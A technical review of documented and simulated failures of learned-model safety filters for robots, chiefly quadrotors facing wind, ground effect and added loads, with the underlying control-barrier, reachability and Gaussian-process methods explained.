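# Documented failures of learned-model safety filters under distribution shift

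## How a safety filter uses a learned model, and what counts as a failure

A safety filter is the part of a robot's control software that checks each action the robot is about to take and replaces the action when it predicts harm. The actions come from a task policy, which may be a hand-written controller, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Safety filters run on drones, cars, walking robots and robot arms. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes one that corrects a pilot's commands to a racing drone at 100 km/h so that the drone stays inside a permitted area. Another runs on a semi-trailer truck whose speed controller balances speed against comfort and does not keep the truck safe by itself.

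A safety filter lets the designer of the task policy concentrate on the task, and the filter can stay the same when the task changes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that the best task policy running behind a perfect filter performs as well as the best policy designed with safety in mind from the start. For most robots, though, nobody can compute a perfect filter, so engineers use approximations.

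To tell a harmful action from a harmless one, a safety filter uses a dynamics model, a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and action. The state is the list of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. Engineers used to write dynamics models from physics, but now they often fit them, wholly or partly, to recorded data. A model fitted this way is called a learned dynamics model. Its predictions can become inaccurate under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use. When that happens, the filter keeps checking and approving actions based on the inaccurate predictions.

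### The loop and the switching rule

A robot's software repeats the same cycle many times a second. The sensors supply the current state, the task policy proposes an action, and the dynamics model predicts the resulting state. The filter then checks that predicted state. If it passes, the action goes to the motors; otherwise a fallback policy, such as a braking controller, takes over.

The failure set contains the states that the system must never reach, such as a collision or a spill. Checking that the predicted state is outside this set is not enough, because the system may already be unable to stay out of it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The filter therefore has to keep the system in the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps it out of the failure set forever.

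A safety value function $V$ turns this into a number. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{action sequences}} \; \min_{\tau \ge 0} \; \ell(x_\tau),$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to the failure set, negative inside it, and $x_\tau$ is the state after time $\tau$. The value is the closest the system will come to failure if it does the best it can from now on. Take a car heading for a wall with no room to swerve. If full braking would stop it two metres short, $V$ is 2. If even full braking would end in the wall, $V$ is negative.

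With $u$ for the proposed action, $\hat f$ for the dynamics model and $\pi^{\text{fb}}$ for the fallback policy, the switching rule is

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } V(\hat f(x,u)) \ge 0 \\ \pi^{\text{fb}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hsu and colleagues give a more cautious version. Their model has a third input, a disturbance $d$, which stands for wind, motor wear and modelling error. The action passes only if $V$ stays non-negative for the worst $d$ in a set the designer has chosen in advance. The size of that set reflects how wrong the designer thinks the model might be.

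The filter allows an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, so a safe fallback remains available at every later cycle, though it may never have to be used. This guarantee requires that the system start inside the safe set and that the real disturbance stay within the set the designer chose.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. The drawback of a cautious filter is its conservatism, the extent to which it blocks actions that would have been safe. For example, Hsu and colleagues describe prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

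### Three common designs

A control barrier function, usually written $h$, is non-negative on the safe set, and the filter allows only actions that keep $h$ from decreasing too fast. The condition is $\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$, where $\dot h$ is the predicted rate of change of $h$ under action $u$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, in the simplest case a constant times $h$. If that constant is 0.5 per second, $h$ may fall by 2 per second when it is 4, by 0.5 when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0, so the system must slow its approach as it nears the border of the safe set. At each cycle the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition, which for most robots is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly. The corrections are smooth, but finding a valid $h$ is hard, and no general method exists for it. The filter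 also checks the condition only at the present instant.

Reachability analysis calculates the safety value function itself. The classical method lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards from the failure set to find the largest safe set, up to numerical error. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Beyond that, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$, often by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on such networks are useful in practice but come with no guarantees. A reachability filter normally applies the switching rule above, leaving the task policy alone until the last moment and then overriding it completely. If the task policy keeps pushing towards the border, the commands can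 chatter back and forth.

Predictive filters keep a backup trajectory instead of an explicit description of the safe set. At each cycle, the filter simulates the proposed action and then looks for a continuation that ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds one, it allows the action and replaces the old plan with the new one. If it finds none, the robot can fall back on the plan from the previous cycle. Some variants search for a new continuation each time, while others only simulate one fixed fallback policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three related filters by the set of states in which each stays inactive. Predictive filters can handle larger systems than grid-based methods can, but they need a lot of onboard computing. Wabersich and colleagues also note that a disturbance can push the system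 into a state from which no acceptable plan exists. The usual remedy is to allow plans that break the limits but penalize them heavily, which leaves no guarantee that the system will return to safety.

In a simulation by the same authors, all three designs kept a pendulum balancing upright within its limits while a task policy pushed it at full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. The barrier function had a notably smaller safe set than the reachability filter. The predictive filter interfered least when it looked 20 steps ahead, but this took several orders of magnitude more computation. It interfered most when it looked only two steps ahead. However, every filter had the exact equations of the pendulum.

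### Where the learned model comes in

The exact equations of a real machine are unknown. Wabersich and colleagues split its true behaviour into a hand-written model, a learned correction and the error that remains after learning. Engineers can ignore this error and tighten the limits by a hand-tuned margin, bound it strictly, or bound it with a chosen probability. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) explains that a wide bound shrinks the safe set and restricts what the robot can do, while a bound that misses the true error gives a guarantee that may not apply to the real system.

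Engineers can use the learned model long before the robot moves, to calculate the safe set and the fallback policy. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do this calculation inside a world model, a learned dynamics model that works on a compressed code, called the latent state, computed from camera images and other sensors. In one of their tests, a simulated car must avoid an obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, then learned $V$ and the fallback policy from imagined drives, each cut off after 25 steps so that it would not wander too far from the recorded data. They note that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used for the world model and the classifier that recognises failures.

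An error at this stage affects both the value function and the fallback policy. The value function may mark a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, and so let a harmful action through. The fallback policy is derived from the same calculation, so it may also steer towards states that are safe only in the model, and the filter can then fail even if it intervenes in time.

A learned model can also enter at a second point, the run-time prediction of what the proposed action will do. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Taylor, Singletary and colleagues worked with a Segway, whose barrier function limits how far and how fast it may tip. They kept the barrier function they had designed and used recorded runs to learn a correction to $\dot h$, the predicted rate at which the Segway approaches its limit. The filter used the corrected rate in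 its condition at every cycle. They state that safety degrades with any error left in that estimate. Many filters rely on a learned model at both points.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The robot may visit states or take actions that are missing from the data. If a Segway's recordings contain only gentle leaning and a new controller tips it harder, the model has to extrapolate even though the physics has not changed. Taylor and colleagues stress that learning itself causes this shift, because engineers use data recorded under one controller to build a better one, which then takes the machine into states the data don't cover. They therefore collected data in rounds, adding each new controller's runs to the dataset, and blended the new controller with the old one using weights that reflected their trust in the model. A common warning sign is ensemble disagreement, the spread between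 the predictions of several models trained on the same data.

The same action in the same state may also have a different effect than before. A car braking at 80 km/h travels much further on ice than on dry asphalt, even if the driver presses the pedal in the same way. Wabersich and colleagues mention road friction, worn components, replacement parts and manufacturing differences between cars of one type. Another example is the fan that drove a quadrotor into the ground in experiments by Fisac and colleagues. This kind of change is hard to detect in advance. If the state does not include friction, every value the filter reads may lie well inside the training data, and the change can be seen only in the outcome of the action.

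Finally, the sensors may show something new while the physics stays the same. For example, a robot arm that has learned to lift a red bag may encounter a blue one of the same weight and shape. The change in colour does not affect a filter that receives only the position and speed of each object. It does affect a filter built on a world model, because colour feeds into the latent state, and the model may confuse the new image with a quite different situation. This confusion is not inevitable, as Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter kept working with bag colours and backgrounds absent from its training data. "Out-of-distribution" means that a state, action or observation is unlike those in the training data, and does not by itself imply a failure.

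Real incidents often combine these kinds of shift. A heavier bag in a new colour changes both the dynamics and the camera image, and a car that slides on ice soon reaches angles that aren't in its recorded data.

### What counts as a documented failure

An incident counts as a documented failure of a learned safety filter, in the strict sense, if it meets four conditions:

1. A safety filter was active, checking actions and able to override them.
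2. The filter's model came wholly or partly from recorded data.
3. Conditions had left that data, in one of the ways just described.
4. Someone observed a violation, meaning that the system entered the failure set.

If the filter intervenes and the fallback policy then crashes the robot, the case meets the fourth condition. A near miss does not, and neither does a needless intervention, which is conservative behavior.

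The third condition is the hardest to establish, because a violation in unfamiliar conditions does not prove that those conditions caused it. Some filters guarantee safety only with a certain probability, and Hsu and colleagues note that these permit a small rate of catastrophic failures even when every modelling assumption holds. If a filter is designed to allow failures in 1% of runs, one failure in a hundred runs on a wet road is within its specification. The strongest cases therefore include a comparison with the same filter, started from a state inside its safe set, in conditions like those of the training data, but few incidents outside a laboratory have such a comparison.

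Much of the relevant evidence falls short of the strict test but is still informative. Some of it comes from learned dynamics models that failed with no filter attached. These failures show that the predictions were wrong, but not that a filter would have approved a harmful action, because some errors, such as placing a wall nearer than it is, only make a filter restrict actions more than necessary.

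In other cases, the active filter's model came from a simulator or from an engineer's own settings. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2025) starts from a problem of this sort. Engineers often design the barrier function for a simplified version of the robot, and differences between that version and the full machine can lead to safety violations. These filters fail for the same reason as learned ones, a mismatch between model and machine, but these cases provide no evidence about how gaps in recorded data arise or how more data would close them.

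The last class is production systems, mainly driverless cars. The harm is real and sometimes well investigated, but the manufacturer does not publish the software. Outsiders may learn that a car wrongly predicted another vehicle's path without learning whether a separate component checked the resulting plan, or what data the prediction was based on. Such a case is good evidence that a learned prediction failed on the road, but it tells us little about any particular filter design.

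## A quadrotor that hit the ground when a fan was switched on

Fisac and colleagues ran three indoor laboratory experiments in which a learning algorithm steered a drone up and down while a safety filter was meant to keep it off the floor and the ceiling. In one, mentioned above as an example of changed dynamics, a fan drove the drone into the ground repeatedly, but engineers had set the filter's error bound by hand. In another, the filter used a bound learned from flight data, and the drone did not crash even though the bound was wrong. Neither flight meets all four conditions for a documented failure, but together they show how a learned bound goes wrong and what happens when nothing catches the error.

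### The drone and its error bound

An on-board controller kept the drone level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the experiments dealt only with vertical flight. The state has two parts, the height $x_1$ and the vertical speed $x_2$, and the dynamics model is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x).$$

Here $u$ is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and $g$ is gravity, −9.8 m/s². To find the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$, the engineers put the drone on a scale and measured how much the reading fell as the thrust rose. The disturbance $d(x)$ includes everything else that accelerates the drone up or down, and it depends on height and speed. The failure set contains every height below 0 m or above 2.8 m, the floor and ceiling of the room.

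Here the filter allows for disturbances within an interval $\hat D(x)$, called the bound, which should contain the unknown disturbance $d(x)$. A wider bound makes the filter step in earlier. Suppose that a drone is falling at 2 m/s and that full thrust slows it by 5 m/s². With no disturbance, it needs 0.4 m to stop. With a bound of ±2 m/s², the filter must allow for braking at only 3 m/s², so it switches to full thrust at a height of 0.67 m. If the true disturbance is −3 m/s², the drone needs 1 m to stop and hits the floor at more than 1 m/s, even though the filter followed its rule. A bound of ±4 m/s² would have prevented this crash, but the filter would then step in at 2 m, leaving little space to fly in a room 2.8 m high.

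### From flight data to a safe set

To avoid guessing the width, Fisac and colleagues estimated the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers an unknown function from scattered measurements. During flight, the software calculates the drone's acceleration, subtracts the acceleration the model predicts without the disturbance, and stores the difference as a measurement of $d$ at that height and speed. The Gaussian process assumes that the disturbance is similar at nearby states. Two length scales, one for height and one for speed, set how quickly this similarity fades. For every state, including those the drone has never visited, the method gives a mean estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which grows with distance from the measurements.

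The bound is the middle 95% of that distribution:

$$\hat D(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x) - 1.96\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + 1.96\,\sigma(x)\,\big].$$

The software evaluates the bound and runs the reachability calculation on the same grid of heights and speeds. It stores the resulting safety value function $V$, safe set and fallback policy in tables that the filter can read quickly.

The 95% confidence level applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds across the whole safe set can be lower, and a flying drone passes through many states. The uncertainty also depends on the length scales, which the software fits to the same flight data. If a short recording makes the disturbance look smoother than it is, the fitted length scales will be too long and the intervals will be too narrow far from the data.

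### A bound fitted to ten seconds of flight

The team first tested the filter on a Pelican drone with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and an untrained task policy, and the drone never crashed. It started in mid-air and went into free fall. Near the floor the filter applied full thrust and the drone levelled off. It hovered there for a while as the filter repeatedly overrode the policy. After about 40 seconds the policy could make the drone climb, and after about 60 seconds the drone roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

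In the next flight, the Pelican followed the same path and started with the same bound, but the software replaced the bound as data came in. After 10 seconds it fitted a Gaussian process, and about 2 seconds later the filter switched to the new safe set. This set was too permissive. The cautious initial set had kept the drone from flying fast near the floor, so the new bound relied on extrapolation for many of the states the new set allowed. Fisac and colleagues attributed the error to the small number of data points.

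The drone did not hit the floor, because a separate check compared new measurements with the bound. Soon after the switch, the measured disturbance kept coming close to the edge of the interval. Several times, the check handed control to the fallback policy, which moved the drone to safer states instead of letting it follow its path down to the floor. A few seconds later the software fitted a new bound to the first 20 seconds of flight. The new safe set was larger than the initial one and smaller than the faulty one, and the drone resumed its path without the check intervening again.

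The case shows that a learned bound can be too narrow even in calm air with unchanged physics. It leaves open whether the faulty safe set would have caused a crash, because nobody flew with that set while the check was off. The main evidence that the set was too permissive is that later sets, computed from more data, were smaller. The drone's whole trajectory stayed inside the last of these sets, even the part flown before the software had computed it.

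### The fan

For the fan experiment, the team used the Hummingbird, a lighter drone that wind disturbs more easily. They set the bound on the model's error by hand to ±2 m/s² at every height and speed, which they considered ample. They also turned off recomputation of the safe set, so both the bound and the safe set stayed fixed throughout the flight. The task policy had the drone follow a slow up-and-down wave.

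About 45 seconds into the flight, a fan came on. It stood on the floor and pointed sideways and slightly upward, so the drone met more of the airflow the lower it flew. The on-board controllers used extra motor power to hold the drone level and in place against the side wind, and this disturbed its vertical motion. The vertical model has no term for side wind, so $d(x)$ included the whole effect.

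Without the check on the bound, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, and did so again the next time its path led down into the airflow. With the check, the filter took over as soon as measurements near the floor disagreed with the bound, and the drone stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The safety filter was active when the drone entered the failure set, so it failed, but it was not a learned filter. Only two constants in its model, both measured on the scale, came from data, and the engineers estimated the bound that the fan exceeded. The result still matters for learned bounds. If ±2 m/s² was ample for calm air, a bound fitted to the 45 seconds before the fan came on would probably have been narrower, and the fan would have exceeded it too. The evidence is limited because the published comparison consists of one trajectory with the check and one without.

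### How the check works, and why its guarantee is local

The check calculates the probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound at the drone's current state, given all measurements so far. For this drone the formula is

$$\lambda(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right),$$

where $d_-$ and $d_+$ are the ends of the bound, $m$ and $s$ are the latest mean and standard deviation of the disturbance at that state, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The task policy keeps control only while $V$ is positive and $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over until both conditions hold again.

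With a bound of ±2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.98 when the estimated disturbance is 1, 0.66 when it is 1.8, and 0.16 when it is 2.5. If the threshold is 0.8, the fallback policy takes over at an estimate of about 1.6, before the disturbance reaches the bound. A freshly learned 95% bound starts with $\lambda = 0.95$ everywhere, so the threshold has to be lower than that. If it is only slightly lower, small deviations trigger the fallback policy, but if it is much lower, the disturbance may leave the bound before the fallback policy takes over.

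This check is much faster than computing a new safe set, which Fisac and colleagues say can take seconds or minutes. However, it only supports the claim that, with a probability of at least $\lambda$, the fallback policy will keep $V$ from falling in the drone's current state. A moment later the drone is in a different state, where the bound may be wrong.

The same paper describes a stronger check. A contour line of $V$ passes through all states with the same value, and the drone has to cross every such line between its current value and zero to reach the failure set. If the bound is right at every state on one of these lines, the fallback policy can turn the drone back wherever it reaches that line, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The check estimates the probability that such a line exists and hands control to the fallback policy when the probability gets too low. This requires a joint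 probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25, too few for a useful estimate. The paper also gives an approximation that needs less computation, but the team flew with the local check and described it as a best-effort approach.

Two features of the fan experiment helped the local check. The airflow grew stronger as the drone descended, so the measurements became inconsistent with the bound while the drone still had room to climb. Also, the right escape near the floor is full thrust whatever the disturbance, whereas the best escape for a car that starts to slide may depend on the friction itself.

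### The cost of staying away, and a faster update

When the check fails, the drone retreats to a smaller part of its safe set. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this contraction overly conservative. They point out that the earlier team recomputed the safe set only when disturbances were small, and relied on contraction alone when the fan was on. They propose recomputing the safe set with the wind included, fast enough for use in flight.

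Three techniques speed up the calculation. The first splits a large system into smaller ones where the equations allow it. The second starts each calculation from the previous safety value function, since a new bound usually changes only part of it. The third solves the problem on a coarse grid, then refines the result on a fine one. Direct calculation is infeasible for a quadrotor model with ten state variables, but the model can be split into two systems with four variables and one with two. Updating one of the four-variable systems took 5,752 seconds after the split, and 42 seconds with all three techniques.

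Herbert and colleagues then recreated the fan experiment in simulation. The simulated wind averaged 3 m/s² at the lowest permitted height, ten times the initial bound of ±0.3 m/s². The drone contracted its safe set and waited. The new method updated the set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for the old one. The wait was only slightly shorter, because most of it was spent collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. After the update, the drone could descend again because the wind was pushing it away from the floor.

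In that simulation the contraction was unnecessary. But the simulated wind pushed the drone upward, whereas the real fan made the real drone hit the ground. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether the original drone was too cautious. It does show that a check on only the size of the error, not its direction, will sometimes keep a robot away from states that have become safer. The simulated drone also sometimes contracted its safe set when there was no wind, because of noise in the disturbance measurements.

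In a simulation of the ten-variable model, the update took 206.6 seconds on average, and the drone stayed in the contracted set during that time. Even with faster computation, a Gaussian process needs measurements from the windy region to narrow its bound there, and the contraction keeps the drone out of that region.

### Ground effect outside the training range

Air also behaves differently close to a surface. A rotor near the ground produces more lift for the same motor speed, which is called ground effect. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, give a standard formula, in which the thrust at height $z$ is the thrust in open air multiplied by

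$$\frac{1}{1 - \mu\left(\frac{D}{8z}\right)^2},$$

where $D$ is the rotor's diameter and $\mu$ is 1 for a single rotor. At a height of one diameter the gain is under 2%, and at a quarter of a diameter it is 33%. The formula assumes a steady airflow, which a landing drone with four rotors does not have. Engineers have to tune $\mu$ for several rotors.

Shi and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network trained on flight data. An expert pilot flew a 1.47 kg drone for about 350 seconds, first at heights between 0.05 and 1.50 m and then in random motions. The network learned to use height, velocity, tilt and motor commands to predict the force that a simple model of the drone does not account for, and the controller subtracted this prediction. In repeated take-offs and landings, the drone stopped 0.13 m above the ground on average under a conventional controller but landed fully under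 the learned one. For flights close to a table, where the lift changes abruptly at the edge, the team collected a second dataset and trained a new network that also received the drone's horizontal position.

Their evidence on conditions outside the training data concerns speed. The training flights covered vertical speeds between −1 and 1 m/s. The team plotted the network's predictions for descents of up to 2 m/s and, because the predictions continued smoothly, concluded that the network generalises to new inputs. But they did not measure the force at those speeds, so the error in the predictions is unknown. If the network predicted too much lift in a fast descent, a safety filter that used it would start braking too late.

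The smoothness came from spectral normalisation, a training method that limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in input. When the team trained a network without it, the controller sometimes gave unexpected commands, which led to a crash. They do not report the drone's state at the time, so the crash cannot be traced to conditions missing from the data. The drone also had no safety filter, only a controller that followed a path.

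Shi and colleagues also prove that their controller is stable. According to the proof, the distance from the planned path shrinks until it is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)\,\big(\lambda_{\min}(K_v) - L_a\rho\big)}.$$

The matrices $\Lambda$ and $K_v$ contain controller settings, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of each. $L_a$ bounds the network's sensitivity, and $\rho$ bounds how fast the motor commands change. The important quantity is $\epsilon_m$, the network's largest error over all states and commands considered. The proof assumes this error is bounded but doesn't give a bound, so it guarantees little at speeds where nobody has measured the error.

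To get such measurements, the drone has to land faster than it has before, using a model with no data from those speeds. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) addresses this by treating each faster landing as a covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the physics does not, and training the model to give wider uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs. The drone lands faster only as far as the uncertainty over the whole trajectory allows. The landing tests used an aerodynamics simulation built on the flight data from *Neural Lander*, so they also do not show how wrong the network is about the real air at higher speeds.

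### Filters that learn the wind during flight

Most later work combines the wind estimate and the safety filter in one calculation, so the bound changes during flight. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning-based Tracking Control for Quadrotors under Wind Disturbances*, put a Gaussian-process interval into a controller that uses control barrier functions to avoid obstacles. The engineer chooses the interval's width, with two standard deviations for about 95% confidence and three for 99.7%. An ordinary Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so engineers often train it before the flight and cannot adapt it to new wind. Schmid, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *A real-time GP based MPC for quadcopters with unknown disturbances*, rewrote the process so that its computing time grows in proportion to the data, which let the drone learn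 within milliseconds. Their controller plans ahead and keeps a larger distance from its limits when the wind forecast is uncertain. Both teams tested their controllers only in simulation.

In *Neural Barriers* (2026), Pan, Catellani and colleagues flew a filter of this type in real wind. They argue that earlier adaptive barrier functions fail in one of two ways. If engineers train the functions before the flight, the estimates can be far off when conditions differ from the training data. If the functions learn during flight, the robot can violate its limits before training finishes. Pan and colleagues make these claims in a review of competing methods and report no measurements of their own to support them.

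Their filter needs no training before the flight. It runs three processes at different speeds:

- About twice a second, a small neural network is ready with a new estimate of the disturbance, trained on the latest flight data.
- Ten times a second, the software compares the network's recent predictions with what happened and sets an error bound.
- A hundred times a second, a control barrier function corrects the commands, assuming the worst disturbance within that bound.

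The bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set an error threshold that new errors exceed at a chosen rate. The standard method assumes that the held-out data and the new data are interchangeable, which is false when the wind is changing. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight than old ones, and discard the old errors whenever a new network takes over. Their method widens the bound after a poor prediction, whereas the check on the Hummingbird could only hand over control. But because the method uses only past errors, the bound at the start of a sudden gust is still one computed for calmer air.

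The guarantee also depends on the chosen rate, which Pan and colleagues set at 60% in their simulations, so the true disturbance can exceed the bound up to 40% of the time. This does not always lead to a collision, because the disturbance may push the drone away from the obstacle. To calculate the errors, the software also has to approximate the true disturbance from changes in speed. A stricter version avoids this approximation, but it requires assumptions about how quickly the disturbance can change and gives a wider bound, which makes the filter more conservative.

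In the hardware test, a 38 g drone flew a figure of eight in a 7.6 m/s wind and kept a safe distance from two obstacles. This shows more directly than the earlier simulations that a filter can cope with wind for which it had no training data.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that does not use a neural network. It compares a list of 250,000 possible wind forces with the drone's most recent motion and uses the one that fits best. In hardware tests, a Crazyflie, a small research drone, had to avoid a circular obstacle while hovering in wind, flying to a goal in wind and hovering with a swinging payload. The list evenly covers a range of forces that the engineers chose, so the filter does not depend on which winds were recorded earlier. In the wind tests, the range was ±0.2 N in each horizontal direction. In a stronger wind, the filter would use a force that is too weak.

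## Drones and robots that changed: new loads, worn parts and draining batteries

Changes to a robot's own body can take it outside its training data, even in a familiar place. When a drone picks up a parcel or its battery drains, the same command has a different effect. Researchers have tested sudden load changes on drones fairly often, though mostly without a safety filter, and have rarely tested slow wear.

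### How a load lengthens the stopping distance

When a drone of mass $m$ flies straight up or down with thrust $T$, its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{T}{m} - g, \qquad g = 9.8\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

A hovering drone has zero acceleration ($a = 0$), so it needs a thrust of $mg$. Its maximum upward acceleration is $a_{\max} = T_{\max}/m - g$, so stopping a fall from speed $v$ takes a distance of at least $v^2/(2a_{\max})$. The table gives these values for a drone with an empty mass of 1 kg and a maximum thrust of 20 N.

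| Total mass | 1.0 kg | 1.3 kg | 1.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust needed to hover | 9.8 N | 12.7 N | 14.7 N |
| Greatest upward acceleration | 10.2 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Distance to stop a fall at 3 m/s | 0.44 m | 0.81 m | 1.27 m |

A 0.3 kg load adds 30% to the drone's mass but cuts its maximum braking deceleration by 45%, because the motors have to cancel gravity before they can slow the drone. If engineers computed the safety value function for the empty drone, the filter switches to full thrust 0.44 m above the floor during a 3 m/s descent. The loaded drone needs 0.81 m to stop, so it hits the floor at about 2 m/s.

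Picking up a load can also turn a safe state into an unsafe one. If the load attaches while the drone is 0.6 m above the floor and descending at 3 m/s, no filter can prevent the impact, even if it uses the correct new mass. The safety proof in *LBA-CBF* covers sudden changes of this kind but assumes this case does not occur.

Loads cause a further problem for a filter based on a control barrier function, because its condition may demand more upward acceleration than the motors can supply. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) points out that conditions a drone could meet with unlimited thrust may be impossible to meet once limits apply. If the condition requires 8 m/s² and the filter's model has the correct mass of 1.3 kg, the filter finds no allowed action, and its software needs another rule for what to do. With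 the old mass in its model, the filter finds an allowed thrust of 17.8 N, but this gives the loaded drone only 3.9 m/s².

Measuring the error in flight doesn't fully solve this. In the fan experiment, the model treated every unexplained acceleration as a disturbance that depended on height and speed, but the error from a load also depends on thrust. For a load of 0.3 kg, the model of the empty drone overestimates the acceleration by about 0.23 m/s² for each newton of thrust, or 2.9 m/s² in a hover and 4.6 m/s² at full thrust. A filter that learned the disturbance perfectly while the drone hovered would predict braking at 7.3 m/s² and step in at 0.62 m, and the drone would still hit the floor at 1.4 m/s.

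### Learned models of loaded drones

In *KNODE-MPC*, Chee, Jiahao and Hsieh (2021) added a neural network to the physics equations of a quadrotor and trained it on simulated and real flights. A controller that plans ahead then used the combined model. They reported that the model generalised beyond its training data, but the network's weights stayed fixed during flight.

The same researchers later simulated a drone whose mass changed in mid-air, in *Online Dynamics Learning for Predictive Control with an Application to Aerial Robots* (Jiahao, Chee and Hsieh, 2022). The drone flew circles for eight seconds. Its mass fell by half after two seconds and rose to 133% of the original after five. One controller used a learned model that stayed fixed during the flight, and the model's training data covered the first change but not the second. In all nine combinations of speed and radius, this controller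 followed the circle less closely than one that used the plain physics equations and the original mass. In the worst case its mean squared error was 0.53, against 0.10 for the plain equations. A third controller, whose model kept training during the flight on 0.15-second batches of data, had the lowest error in all nine combinations.

The likely reason is that the fixed model had learned to predict the motion of a drone lighter than the original, which is even further from 133% of the original mass. In a safety filter, this error would be dangerous because a filter that models a light drone overestimates how hard a heavy one can brake and intervenes too late.

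In hardware tests, Jiahao and colleagues attached a 1.3 g object to a flying 32 g Crazyflie drone and made ten runs with each method. The model that kept training had a median error 55% lower than the plain equations and 21% lower than the fixed model. This was an easy test for the fixed model, because they had trained it on flights with the object attached and the load added only 4% to the drone's mass. Even so, its sideways errors were larger than those of the model that kept training.

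In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) trained a network entirely on simulated flights of a 1 kg drone, then attached a 0.35 kg load to a real one. Without adaptation, the typical position error was 13.6 cm on a figure of eight and 13.4 cm on a circle, and the drone stayed below its planned height. When the software adjusted about 1% of the network's parameters during flight, the errors fell to 10.7 cm and 9.9 cm, and the drone reached its planned height after about seven seconds.

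The paper reports no errors for the real drone without the load, so it is unclear how much of the 13 cm error came from the extra mass. The controller also separately corrected for forces missing from the model, which probably hid part of the model's error. The seven seconds the model took to catch up may matter more for safety than the 13 cm, because a filter running at the controller's rate of 100 times a second would make about 700 checks in that time.

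Other teams have adapted learned models to changes in the drone. Saviolo, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning of Discrete-Time Dynamics for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control*, updated the last layer of a network at every control step. They report that their quadrotor coped with a load hanging from a cable and with changed propellers, neither of which was in the training data. *Enhancing Sample Efficiency and Uncertainty Compensation in Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2023) keeps the *KNODE-MPC* network fixed in flight and adds a fast adaptive term to correct for the network's errors.

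These are all methods for following a planned path, and no safety filter checked their commands. The published errors measure distance from that path, not violations of a safety limit. They show that a new load makes a learned model inaccurate and that a few seconds of data remove part of the error.

### Loads and safety filters

*LBA-CBF* reports a test in which a Crazyflie drone hovered beside an obstacle with a weight swinging from a rope below it. A barrier-function filter with a fixed model let the drone cross its safety limit. An adaptive filter, which repeatedly picks the candidate force that best fits the latest motion, kept the drone within the limit, even after the researchers cut the rope in flight. They could not test the cut with the fixed filter because it had already failed with the weight attached.

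A real violation occurred while the filter was active, but engineers specified the fixed model rather than learning it from recorded data, so the case does not meet the strict definition. The filter's model also covered only horizontal motion and treated the weight as a sideways force. The test therefore concerns the pull of a swinging load and provides little evidence about the loss of braking.

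A simulation in the same paper did include that loss. The drone was 30% heavier than the fixed model assumed, and it had to descend through five gates while the wind reversed three times. The results over 26 random starts were as follows:

- The filter with the fixed model avoided every obstacle in 46% of runs and never reached the goal.
- Three adaptive filters, which estimated an unknown force but not the mass, avoided every obstacle in 62%, 69% and 88% of runs.
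- A robust filter, designed for the worst wind and drag, never hit anything, but only because it climbed out of the course within 0.35 seconds.
- The adaptive filter with the load among its candidate settings was safe and reached the goal every time.

Load and wind changed together, so the percentages don't separate their effects. Every collision the researchers observed with the adaptive filters came after the filter had found no solution near an obstacle. In every such case they examined, no allowed thrust met all the conditions. The software then passed on the command of the task policy, which steered straight for the goal and ignored obstacles, so this rule removes the filter's protection when the drone is closest to a collision.

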